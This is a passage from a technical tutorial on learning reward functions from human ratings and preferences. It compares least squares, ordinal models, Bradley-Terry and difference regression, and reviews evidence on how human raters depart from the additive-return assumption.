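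They trained on about 500 conversations rated by one annotator and tested on 459 others rated by the second. Conversations between people rarely go very badly, so they also added about 200 randomly generated sequences to the training data and gave them the lowest rating. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.20 for their method, 0.07 for a reinforcement learning method that used the ratings directly as rewards, and about zero for inverse reinforcement learning from the highly rated conversations. The correlation between the two annotators was only 0.21, so 0.20 is about as high as could be expected.

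But the same figure casts doubt on the premise that the annotators differed only in strictness. If they had, they would have put nearly all the pairs in the same order. They agreed on only 63%, when guessing would give 50%, and many conversations received opposite ratings such as 2 and 6. Sugiyama and colleagues also didn't try a regression with an offset for each annotator, so it remains unclear whether they needed to discard the numbers.

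El Asri and colleagues made the practical objection in 2013 that each user would have to rate several dialogues, or a third party would have to rate them all, because a comparison cancels out a rater's strictness only if the same person gave both scores. In the earlier example, a strict rater scored A and B at 6 and −1, and a lenient rater, whose scores are all 4 points higher, gave C a 2. Comparing scores across the two raters wrongly puts C above B. If the lenient rater also scores A, at 10, the comparisons within each rater are A over B and A over C. Both are correct, but they don't determine whether the robot should take P or Q. The differences between the same scores, 7 and 8, are enough to recover both weights exactly.

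### What the order leaves open

Now suppose a single rater has scored all three paths, and the algorithm knows only that A beats B and B beats C. In terms of the weights,

$$G(A) - G(B) = 2w_{road} - w_{mud} > 0, \qquad G(B) - G(C) = -(w_{road} + w_{mud}) > 0.$$

The second condition again puts Q above P. Together, the two conditions also imply that mud has a negative value, but they don't determine the sign of road. If mud is worth −1, road can be worth anything between −0.5 and 1, and its true value on this scale is 0.67. Comparing A with Q would rule out the negative values, as rating Q did for the ordinal model, but road could still be worth anything between 0 and 1.

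### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons can reveal more than an order if the rater is sometimes inconsistent. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of preferring one trajectory to another as

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{G(\tau_i)}}{e^{G(\tau_i)} + e^{G(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_i) - G(\tau_j))}}.$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, whose ideas Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. In the recipe of Kaufmann and colleagues, the rater perceives each return with a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the recipe gives the Bradley–Terry model. Gaussian errors give the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model.

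For a linear reward, maximum likelihood minimises

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \log\Big(1 + e^{-w \cdot (\psi(\tau_i) - \psi(\tau_j))}\Big),$$

which is logistic regression on differences in feature totals. Adding a constant to every return changes nothing, so the rater's zero drops out.

As in the cumulative model, the assumed noise lets us convert frequencies into distances. B's return is 1 higher than C's, so the model predicts that the rater prefers B 73% of the time. Conversely, if we observe that 73%, we can recover the gap of 1 from the log odds, $\log(0.73/0.27)$. A's return is 7 higher than B's, so the model predicts that the rater will wrongly prefer B about once in 1,100 comparisons. Measuring this larger gap directly therefore takes thousands of comparisons.

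The conversion also depends on the logistic curve. If the rater's choices follow these percentages but the analyst assumes Gaussian errors, the gap between A and B is about five times the gap between B and C, instead of seven times. Relative to mud at −1, road is then worth 0.58 rather than 0.67. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) argues that choosing the curve in advance risks misspecifying it. Yamasaki's method learns the curve from the data, alternating between estimating the players' strengths and fitting a non-decreasing curve to the win rates. He found that this could improve predictions of football, baseball and tennis results.

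The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If the rater usually prefers the first item to the second and the second to the third, the preference for the first over the third must be at least as strong as either of those. Fang and colleagues point out that this rules out cycles such as rock–paper–scissors. One set of scores can't produce a cycle, but combining scores from several raters can. Suppose three raters score paths A, B and C as (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model's best fit gives all three paths the same return.

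### When the comparisons come from scores

The model suits a rater who compares the same two trajectories many times. When comparisons are computed from a single score per trajectory, the same trajectory wins every time. Noise is then visible only when scores for different trajectories contradict each other, for instance when one muddy path scores above a dry path and another muddy path scores below it.

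The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of data. The 700 training sequences of Sugiyama and colleagues, real and random together, yielded 149,515 pairs, but one careless rating affects every pair that includes it. Fang and colleagues describe a similar practice of breaking a ranking into pairs and treating them as independent. This can be a reasonable way to estimate the weights, but the likelihood is no longer the true one, and error bars computed from it without correction will be too narrow.

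If the scores contain no contradictions, no finite weights maximise the likelihood, just as with noiseless ratings in the cumulative model. The true weights give the three comparisons in the field a joint probability of 0.73. Doubling the weights raises it to 0.88, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 0.9999. When every item has its own free return, a 1957 theorem by Ford, which Fang and colleagues cite, gives the exact condition for finite returns to maximise the likelihood. For every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. The condition fails here because path A never loses.

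A penalty on the squared size of the weights makes the answer finite, but it also determines whatever the comparisons leave open. As the penalty shrinks, the value of mud falls without limit, while the value of road approaches about 0.23. Road's value becomes negligible relative to mud's, so the robot has almost no reason to prefer A to Q.

### Keeping the size of the difference

One way to use more of the information in the scores is to add a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss:

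$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-(G(\tau_i) - G(\tau_j) - m_{ij})}\Big).$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is larger when the scores are further apart, and training strongly increases the difference in return until it exceeds this margin. Llama 2 was trained with hand-set margins of this kind, but the developers dropped them in Llama 3 because the gains had diminished. In the field example, using the score differences 7, 1 and 8 as margins raises the limiting value of road from 0.23 to 2.23, which is well above zero. The value of mud still falls without limit because the loss never penalises a difference for being too large.

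Squared error penalises differences in both directions. Difference regression minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} \Big( (v_i - v_j) - w \cdot \big(\psi(\tau_i) - \psi(\tau_j)\big) \Big)^2.$$

The rater who adds 5 to every score reports 11, 4 and 3 for A, B and C. Subtracting one score from another cancels the extra 5 points. The difference between A and B gives $2w_{road} - w_{mud} = 7$, and the difference between B and C gives $-w_{road} - w_{mud} = 1$. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $3w_{road} = 6$, so road is worth 2 and mud −3.

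This is the same fit as ordinary least squares with an intercept. For $n$ trajectories with errors $e_i$, the sum of $(e_i - e_j)^2$ over all pairs equals $n$ times the sum of $(e_i - \bar e)^2$, and a free intercept subtracts the mean error. With several raters, taking differences only within each rater's scores is equivalent to fitting a separate intercept for each rater, except that the raters may be weighted differently.

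Taking differences between scores removes a constant offset, but it doesn't correct a distorted scale. With the rater who gave the three paths 5, 4 and 1 stars, difference regression gives −0.67 for road and −2.33 for mud, the same wrong answer as before.

Difference regression is pairwise, yet it is still distance minimisation. Whether to work with pairs and whether to model the rater's response as a probability distribution are separate choices:

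| | One trajectory at a time | Two trajectories at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | least squares on scores | least squares on score differences |
| Probability model | censored regression, ordinal models | Bradley-Terry model |

Bradley-Terry differs from ordinary least squares both in cancelling the offset and in using a logistic loss, so if it performs better, either change could be the cause. Difference regression would also cancel the offset.

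### When differences beat raw scores

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, isolate the first choice by fitting the same numerical data in two ways. Value regression fits the scores, and value difference regression fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. Their data consist of $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ scored answers each, so there are $N = N_x N_a$ scores in total. They assume that the true reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is

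$$r^*(x, a) = f^*(x, a) + b^*(x).$$

The learner can represent $f^*$, but $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt. It might reflect the prompt's difficulty, or a rater's leniency if the same person scored every answer to that prompt. A language model can't choose its prompts, so $b^*$ has no effect on which answer is best.

It can still ruin value regression. Suppose the only feature is the number of worked examples in an answer, and each example adds one point to the score. An easy prompt has answers with 1 and 2 examples, which score 9 and 10. A hard prompt has answers with 5 and 6 examples, which score 3 and 4. A line fitted to all four scores falls by 1.35 points per example, even with an intercept, because answers to the hard prompt have more examples and lower scores. Comparing answers within each prompt gives the correct value, 1 point per example.

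Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average from both the true and the predicted rewards, since this is the error that matters for choosing an answer. The table leaves out constants and, for the linear class, logarithmic factors.

| Rewards the learner can represent | Value regression | Value difference regression |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | $2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)L$ | $\left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)L$ |
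| Linear in $d$ features | $\varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_x d}{N_x} + \frac{\varepsilon_z d}{N_x^2} + \frac{(\varepsilon_a + \sigma^2)d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}$ | $\frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}$ |

The most important term is $\varepsilon$, the smallest mean squared error of any available reward against the full reward, including $b^*$. In the example with two prompts, it is 1.47. More data doesn't reduce it, and the bounds for difference regression don't include it.

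In the first row, $F$ is the largest value any reward on the list can take, $R$ is the largest possible score, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $L$ grows with the logarithm of the length of the list. Large prompt effects can make $R$ much bigger than $F$. With 200 prompts and 50 answers to each, value regression divides the term $FR$ by 200, and difference regression divides it by 10,000. Both methods keep a term in $F^2/N_x$, because extra answers to the same prompts give little information about new prompts.

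These are upper bounds, so a larger bound doesn't prove that a method does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore also construct a case in which value regression keeps choosing badly no matter how many prompts it gets, while the probability that difference regression makes any mistake shrinks exponentially.

### The price of differencing

Differencing is less attractive when there is no prompt effect to remove. Suppose the field's rater places zero correctly, and each score has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Fitting the raw scores of A, B and C estimates the sum of the two weights with a standard deviation of 0.45. Fitting differences raises this to 1.41, because the estimate then depends only on the difference between B and C. The true sum is −1, so the robot correctly takes Q about 99% of the time with raw scores and only 76% of the time with differences.

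The bounds for linear rewards contain the same trade-off. The terms $\varepsilon_x$, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_z$ measure how the error from $b^*$ spreads between prompts, within prompts and in the worst case. They and $\varepsilon$ are all zero if the learner can represent the full reward. The remaining terms depend on the features. The number $d_C$ counts the independent directions in which answers to the same prompt differ, so it is never more than $d$. A sharper analysis of value regression removes the advantage this seems to give difference regression.

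The constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_C$ measure how much a rare observation can matter for single answers and for differences, respectively. Lee and colleagues show by example that either can be far larger. In the first case, one prompt has two possible answers with a single feature, which is 1 for the common answer and 2 for the other, which appears 1% of the time. Every score helps to estimate the feature's weight, so $\alpha_0$ is about 2. A difference is informative only if it includes the rare answer, so $\alpha_C$ is about 7. In the second case, a feature describes the prompt and is present in only 1% of prompts. Value regression has to estimate its weight from those few prompts, so $\alpha_0$ is about 7. Differencing removes the feature, and $\alpha_C$ is about 1.4.

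To see how large these effects are, Lee and colleagues simulated a problem with 200 contexts, standing in for prompts, and 8 scored actions in each. The actions were the corners of a cube, and the reward depended on the context and on which of two opposite faces the action belonged to. In each context, most recorded actions came from one face, and an action came from the other with probability $\delta$. A term that depended only on the context shifted the scores by a typical size of $\beta$, while the part of the reward that depended on the action had a typical size of 1.

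The table gives the average reward lost through bad choices under value regression, minus the loss under difference regression. Positive numbers favour difference regression.

| Share of actions from the other face, $\delta$ | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.20 | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

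Value regression did better whenever there was no context effect, but its advantage was tiny unless one face was missing. At $\delta = 0.02$, only about 30 of the 200 contexts would contain actions from both faces, but that was enough to keep the disadvantage of differencing to 0.004. The disadvantage of ignoring a large context effect was about 60 times as large. For a user who doesn't know how large the prompt effects are, differencing seems safer, as long as the data include some comparisons between the kinds of answer that matter. Differencing can't be used if each prompt has only one scored answer.

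The evidence outside simulations is more mixed. Lee and colleagues found that difference regression chose better language-model answers once each prompt had at least 64 scored answers, but they also cite a 2017 experiment on Atari games in which neither comparisons nor returns were consistently the better training signal. Their theorems cover only squared error, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss.

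A user can also combine the two methods, as Lee and colleagues did by minimising a weighted mixture of the two squared errors. They chose the weight that gave the best predictions of score differences in contexts held out from training. For every positive $\delta$ they tried, the mixture performed close to the better of the two methods. At $\delta = 0$ it did worse than value regression, because the held-out differences, like those used in training, contained no comparison between the two faces.

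## How human raters depart from the assumptions

Each method makes assumptions about the rater, even when the user doesn't state them. The table lists these assumptions by the three parts of a rater model, with a column for agreement between raters.

| Method | Quantity judged | Link | Noise | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on scores | return | straight line | averages to zero on every trajectory | same line for all, unless each rater has an offset and a scale |
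| Censored regression | return | straight line, flat at the ends of the scale | Gaussian | as for least squares |
| Cumulative model | return | steps of any width at fixed thresholds | logistic or Gaussian, constant spread | same thresholds, unless each rater has a severity |
| Rating-based reinforcement learning | return | steps set by the number of clips in each class | one consistency setting for all clips | same classes |
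| R4 | return | any steps that keep the order | better trajectories get higher ratings on average | same classes |
| Difference regression | return, plus anything constant within a group | straight line | differences average to zero | same scale, any offset |
| Bradley-Terry model | return, plus anything constant within a pair | logistic curve for the choice | independent from pair to pair | same returns |

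The methods differ mainly in the link and the noise. They all assume that the rater judges something close to the return, which is the assumption with the most evidence against it.

### Do people add up rewards?

Adding a step with a negative reward always lowers a return, but people's judgements of whole episodes don't follow this rule. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, becoming less painful but still hurting. When they chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

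An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, described by Kahneman and colleagues, is closer to what a rater of trajectories does. People saw a series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. They found the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although its total discomfort is higher (19 versus 15). The average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 versus 8). Across all the episodes, the worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variance in the judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule.

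Every method in the table would learn the wrong rewards from a rater like this. Suppose the field also has gravel, worth −1 per step, and the rater scores a path by the average of its worst and last steps. A path with a single mud step scores −3. A path with a mud step and then a gravel step scores −2, although its return is lower. The paths differ only in the gravel, so least squares assigns gravel a value of +1. Ordinal models and comparisons must also give it a positive value to reproduce the rater's order. The robot would then go out of its way to walk on gravel.

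The evidence for the peak-end rule is mixed. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found that the peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluation of it. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about equally well. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with a plot and found that averages predicted the overall judgement better than the peak and end did. Evidence reviewed in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) suggests that the rule is also weaker for ordinary days than for painful procedures.

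Duration neglect is better established. Alaybek and colleagues found that duration had essentially no effect. In Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, 32 students watched short and long versions of film clips. The long versions of the pleasant clips lasted three times as long, but the average rating rose only from 49.7 to 52.9 on a 100-point scale. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, peak and end of people's moment-by-moment ratings during a demanding mental task each predicted their later judgement of it, but the total did not.

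If raters average instead of adding, we can correct for this by dividing each trajectory's feature totals by its length before fitting. An averaging rater gives A a 2 and B a −0.5, and the corrected regression returns the true weights of 2 and −3. However, the shares of road and mud in a path always sum to one, so the regression can no longer distinguish an offset in the rater's scores from a constant added to every step's reward. As with trajectories of equal length, such an offset could then send the robot along P.

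A peak-end rater is harder to model. The worst step under an unknown linear reward is $\min_t w \cdot \phi(s_t)$, which isn't linear in $w$, so the closed form no longer applies. Both families could still use this minimum in place of the return, but the user would have to know that raters score this way. Most of these experiments measured people's feelings, and a person who scores a robot's driving may well pay more attention to duration. A language model's single answer has only one step, so there are no step rewards to add.

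### Outcomes or decisions

People may also judge a trajectory by how good its decisions were, rather than by the reward it earned. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher return, because its clip ends just before the crash and so contains no penalty, while the second car is penalised for the scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

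Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, the amount by which a clip's actions fall short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(G(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\big).$$

The first car has a high regret because $V^*(s_T)$ is very low just before a crash.

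One experiment tested whether return or regret better predicts people's preferences. Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, then chose between pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model, roughly equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

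Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from these preferences. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The return model's success depended on a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it did worse than acting at random.

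Scoring complete trajectories removes much of this problem. At the end of a task $V^*(s_T)$ is zero, so in a deterministic environment a rater who judges regret reports $G(\tau) - V^*(s_0)$. If all trajectories start in the same place, this is the return minus a constant, which an intercept absorbs. If they start in different places, each start needs its own intercept. Suppose A and Q are the best available paths from two different starts. The rater gives both a 0 because neither could have been better, and a method that pools the two scores assigns road a value of zero. Comparing trajectories only with others from the same start avoids this error. For a language model, the start is the prompt, and a rater who marks each answer against the best possible answer to that prompt creates a prompt effect that difference regression removes.

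Even in a complete trajectory, chance can give a bad decision a high return. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A rater who judges outcomes will score the purchase highly when the ticket wins, but a rater who judges decisions will give it a low score whether it wins or not.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines algorithms that treat regret-based preferences as if they were based on returns. If the reward model is flexible enough, it learns to give each action its negative regret, which is zero for the best actions and below zero for all others. An agent that maximises this reward still behaves optimally in the same environment. The reward becomes unreliable when an action's consequences change, as they might in a new environment, because the learned penalties still reflect the old consequences.

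### Scores that depend on what came before

A rater who follows a robot through its training sees the robot's behaviour improve, and may start to expect more. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every group saw the same acceptable but roundabout route. The average feedback on its first step was:

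| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people judge an action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the dog currently does. This explains the praise after bad behaviour but not the −18.3, because repeating acceptable behaviour has an advantage of about zero. The trainers seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the goal as well as with its past behaviour.

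These people gave feedback on single steps, but a similar shift in scores for whole trajectories would badly distort the learned reward. Suppose the field's rater scores each path by its return minus the return of the path the robot usually takes. Early in training the robot usually takes C, with a return of −2, so the rater gives B a score of 1. Later it usually takes A, with a return of 6, so Q gets −4. B is Q plus one step in mud, and it has the higher score, so any method that pools the two scores gives mud a positive reward. Least squares without an intercept gives it +5.

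Converting the scores into comparisons doesn't help, because the order is already wrong. Showing the rater B and Q side by side would help, since the rater would then judge both against the same expectations. Another remedy is to give each round of training its own offset, as if a different person had done the scoring. This works only if each round contains several different trajectories. If the rater scores one trajectory per round, the offsets alone can fit every score, and the scores provide no information about the reward.

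### Uneven scales and ceilings

As trajectories improve, more of them also reach the top of the scale. Suppose the field's scale ends at 6 and the robot discovers a path with five road steps, worth 10. The rater can only give it a 6, the same score as path A. Least squares on these two scores estimates road's value as 1.41, while censored regression correctly treats both as evidence that road is worth at least 2. An ordinal model also treats the top category as open-ended. None of these models can recover the difference between the two paths from their scores, but a side-by-side comparison still can.

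Raters also differ in how they use the scale. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that collects judgements on which online videos should be widely recommended. The platform uses comparisons because its designers feared that contributors would overuse extreme scores, and that demanding reviewers would give mathematics videos lower marks for reliability than easygoing reviewers gave to other topics. These were concerns behind the design, not measured effects, though the large offsets that Raj found between PRISM participants support the concern about reviewers. Tournesol's contributors can still overuse extremes, because they indicate how much better one video is on a slider from 0 to 100.

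### When scoring beats comparing

A score from 0 to 100 could carry far more information than a choice between two items, but only if people can score accurately. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numerical answers or to say which of two items had the larger value. To compare the errors of the two groups, the researchers converted each worker's numbers into comparisons.

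| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
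| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring in every task. If people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads, the error rates should have been about the same. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is a different mental process. The comparisons in the previous section therefore don't gain this accuracy, because an algorithm computes them from scores and nobody asks the rater to compare.

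The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed. Comparing barely reduced this disagreement for taglines. Comparison removes differences in strictness but not in taste. The times are also a poor guide for trajectories. Comparing two clips means watching both, and the participants in White and colleagues' study gave ratings faster than comparisons.

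To find out when the extra information in a score outweighs the extra noise, Shah and colleagues analysed the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. They assumed Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$ for scores and $\sigma_o^2$ for comparisons, and item qualities between $-B$ and $B$. With many judgements spread evenly over the items or pairs, comparing is certain to have the lower squared error if

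$$\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_c^2,$$

and scoring is certain to have the lower squared error if

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2,$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Neither condition depends on the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a condition of the same form.

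The constants are too loose to settle practical cases. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, the first condition holds only if the noise variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons, and the second only if it is less than 1/5,000 of that of comparisons. Shah and colleagues instead recommend a small trial on items whose true values are known.

They ran such a test on three of their tasks, estimating the true values from five randomly chosen workers in each group and repeating this 100 times. Scoring had the lower squared error only for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had similar error rates to begin with, and the difference was negligible (0.350 against 0.358). For distances between cities, comparing had about half the squared error (0.168 against 0.330). Some of this advantage may come from the model used for scores, which had no separate offset or scale for each worker.

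### Helping raters score consistently

Showing raters their earlier scores can stop their standards from drifting. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), a person scores each trajectory from 0 to 10 while the screen shows four earlier trajectories with their scores. Two of these have predicted returns closest to the new trajectory's, and the other two follow the most similar paths. The person can revise the old scores or skip a trajectory that is hard to judge.

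The display changes how the rater scores, and the method also changes the model by converting the scores into comparisons with soft labels. A large gap between two scores counts as a near-certain preference and a small gap as close to even odds, so a wrong order between two similar scores does little harm.

In a test with at most four people, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. The test had no group without the reminders, so it doesn't show whether they made the scores more consistent. The reminders could also bias the scores. The current reward model picks two of the four examples, so if it wrongly predicts a high return for a poor trajectory, the rater sees that trajectory next to highly scored ones and may score it too generously.

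Anchored scales, which attach a description or an example to certain points, also influence how raters score. Descriptions alone may not be enough. In the virtual-dog experiment, the slider had labelled points, from praise and treats down to scolding and a mild electric shock, and the feedback still depended on the dog's past behaviour. However, those labels described the trainer's reaction rather than the dog's performance. Fixed example trajectories seem more promising because they stay the same while the robot improves. If every rater also scores the examples, they provide the overlap needed to estimate each rater's offset.

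### Training people to fit the model

A more ambitious approach is to keep the model and teach people to judge as it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, steering people towards judging by either return or regret. Some people saw the return or regret next to each clip. Others learned how to calculate it, then judged clips either from the same game or from a new one with different rewards. For a final group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for return) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

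| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Choices moved towards the target? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | return | 39 / 42 | yes | better |
| Number on screen | regret | 43 / 42 | yes | better |
| Training, same game | return | 10 / 10 | yes | worse |
| Training, same game | regret | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
| Training, new game | return | 10 / 10 | yes | better |
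| Training, new game | regret | 10 / 10 | no | better |
| Reworded question | return | 9 / 9 | slightly | better |
| Reworded question | regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | better |

Showing raters the number requires knowing the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people can be steered. Training raters is feasible in practice, but training in regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired people out. Training in regret also had less room to help, because untrained people in the new game already fitted the regret model better than people trained on return fitted the return model.

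Closer agreement with a model doesn't guarantee a better reward. People who learned to judge returns in the original game agreed more closely with the return-based model, yet the rewards learned from their choices were worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to return-based preferences leaving much of the reward undetermined. The other entries in the last column are also fairly weak evidence, because no significance test supports them and only the number-on-screen experiment had more than ten people per group.

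The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider the rewards in the clip and the prospects at its end, including the effects of luck. The only significant shift was towards regret, which leaves out luck.

The main objection to training people is that it may change what they express about their values, as well as how clearly they express it. These experiments can't rule that out, because the researchers taught everyone the rewards at the start. Participants were applying someone else's objective, and nobody checked whether their own values would have survived the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to leave the underlying reward alone and change only how people use it. But they also cite findings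 that annotators often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm.

The objection matters most when the error is in the model rather than the rater. In the cold-water experiment, Kahneman and colleagues reasonably call the choice of more pain a mistake. But someone who gives a car journey a very low score because of one near-collision may really think the journey was that bad, even if the other 200 steps were pleasant. Training this person to add up the steps would make their scores fit an additive reward better, but it would hide that the reward lacks something they care about. Adding a feature for near-collisions would change the model instead of the person's judgement.

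Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of preferences by asking different questions, and giving each set its own model. Judgements of outcomes would then show that winning the lottery is better than losing, and judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

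## When each approach recovers the intended objective

Some of these departures from the assumptions average out as scores accumulate, while others put the true reward out of reach however many scores there are. Both families of method share three conditions:

- The rater judges the return. A rater who marks each path by its worst step breaks this condition.
- The true reward lies in the set of rewards that the method can represent. The telephone system broke this condition, because it recorded wanted and unwanted appointments as the same state.
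- The scored trajectories have coverage, meaning that they span the behaviour the final policy will produce. Paths B and C alone don't, since they always mix road and mud equally.

In addition, least squares requires the scores to equal the return on average, and a probabilistic model requires its distribution of responses to be correct.

### A bound for errors of limited size

Burchfiel and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by acting on the learned reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between a score and the true return, and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between a score and the fitted return. Two policies matter: $\pi^*$, which is best under the true reward, and $\hat\pi$, which is best under the learned one. If the expected feature totals of both lie in the convex hull of the scored trajectories' totals (the set of all their weighted averages), then

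$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le 2(\delta + \varepsilon),$$

where $V$ is the expected true return. With scoring errors of up to 0.5 and fitting errors of up to 0.3, the agent loses at most 1.6.

On each scored trajectory, the learned return is within 0.3 of the score and the score is within 0.5 of the true return, so the learned return is wrong by at most 0.8. Returns are linear in the feature totals, so the same limit holds for any weighted average of the trajectories, including the best policy and $\hat\pi$. If the best policy's true return is 10, its learned return is at least 9.2. The learned return of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high, so its true return is at least 8.4.

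The convex hull condition requires at least one scored trajectory to have a true return as high as the best policy's average, because an average can't exceed its largest member. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover learning good behaviour from bad examples alone. A more general theorem in the same paper covers some policies outside the hull. If a policy's totals are a sum of the trajectories' totals with non-negative weights that add up to $\alpha$, its error is at most $\alpha(\delta + \varepsilon)$. Path Q lies outside the hull of A, B and C, but its totals are a third of A's, so $\alpha$ is 1/3. Path P's totals are a third of A's plus half of C's, so $\alpha$ is 5/6. With $\delta + \varepsilon = 0.8$, the robot can lose at most $(1/3 + 5/6) \times 0.8 \approx 0.93$ when it chooses between P and Q. Choosing P would lose it 1, so it must choose Q.

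More data can loosen this bound and doesn't shrink it to zero. When there are only as many independent trajectories as features, least squares fits every score exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is $2\delta$. As scores accumulate, the fitted weights approach the true ones. The gap between each fitted return and its score then approaches the scoring error, so $\varepsilon$ approaches $\delta$ and the bound rises to $4\delta$. This happens even though the weights improve, because the bound depends only on the largest errors and doesn't reflect how scoring errors average out.

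In return, the bound holds for errors of any kind, including systematic ones, though it may be too large to be useful. For the worst-step rater in the field, $\delta$ is 4, so the bound is at least 8, which is the whole gap between the best and worst paths.

### A bound that shrinks as scores accumulate

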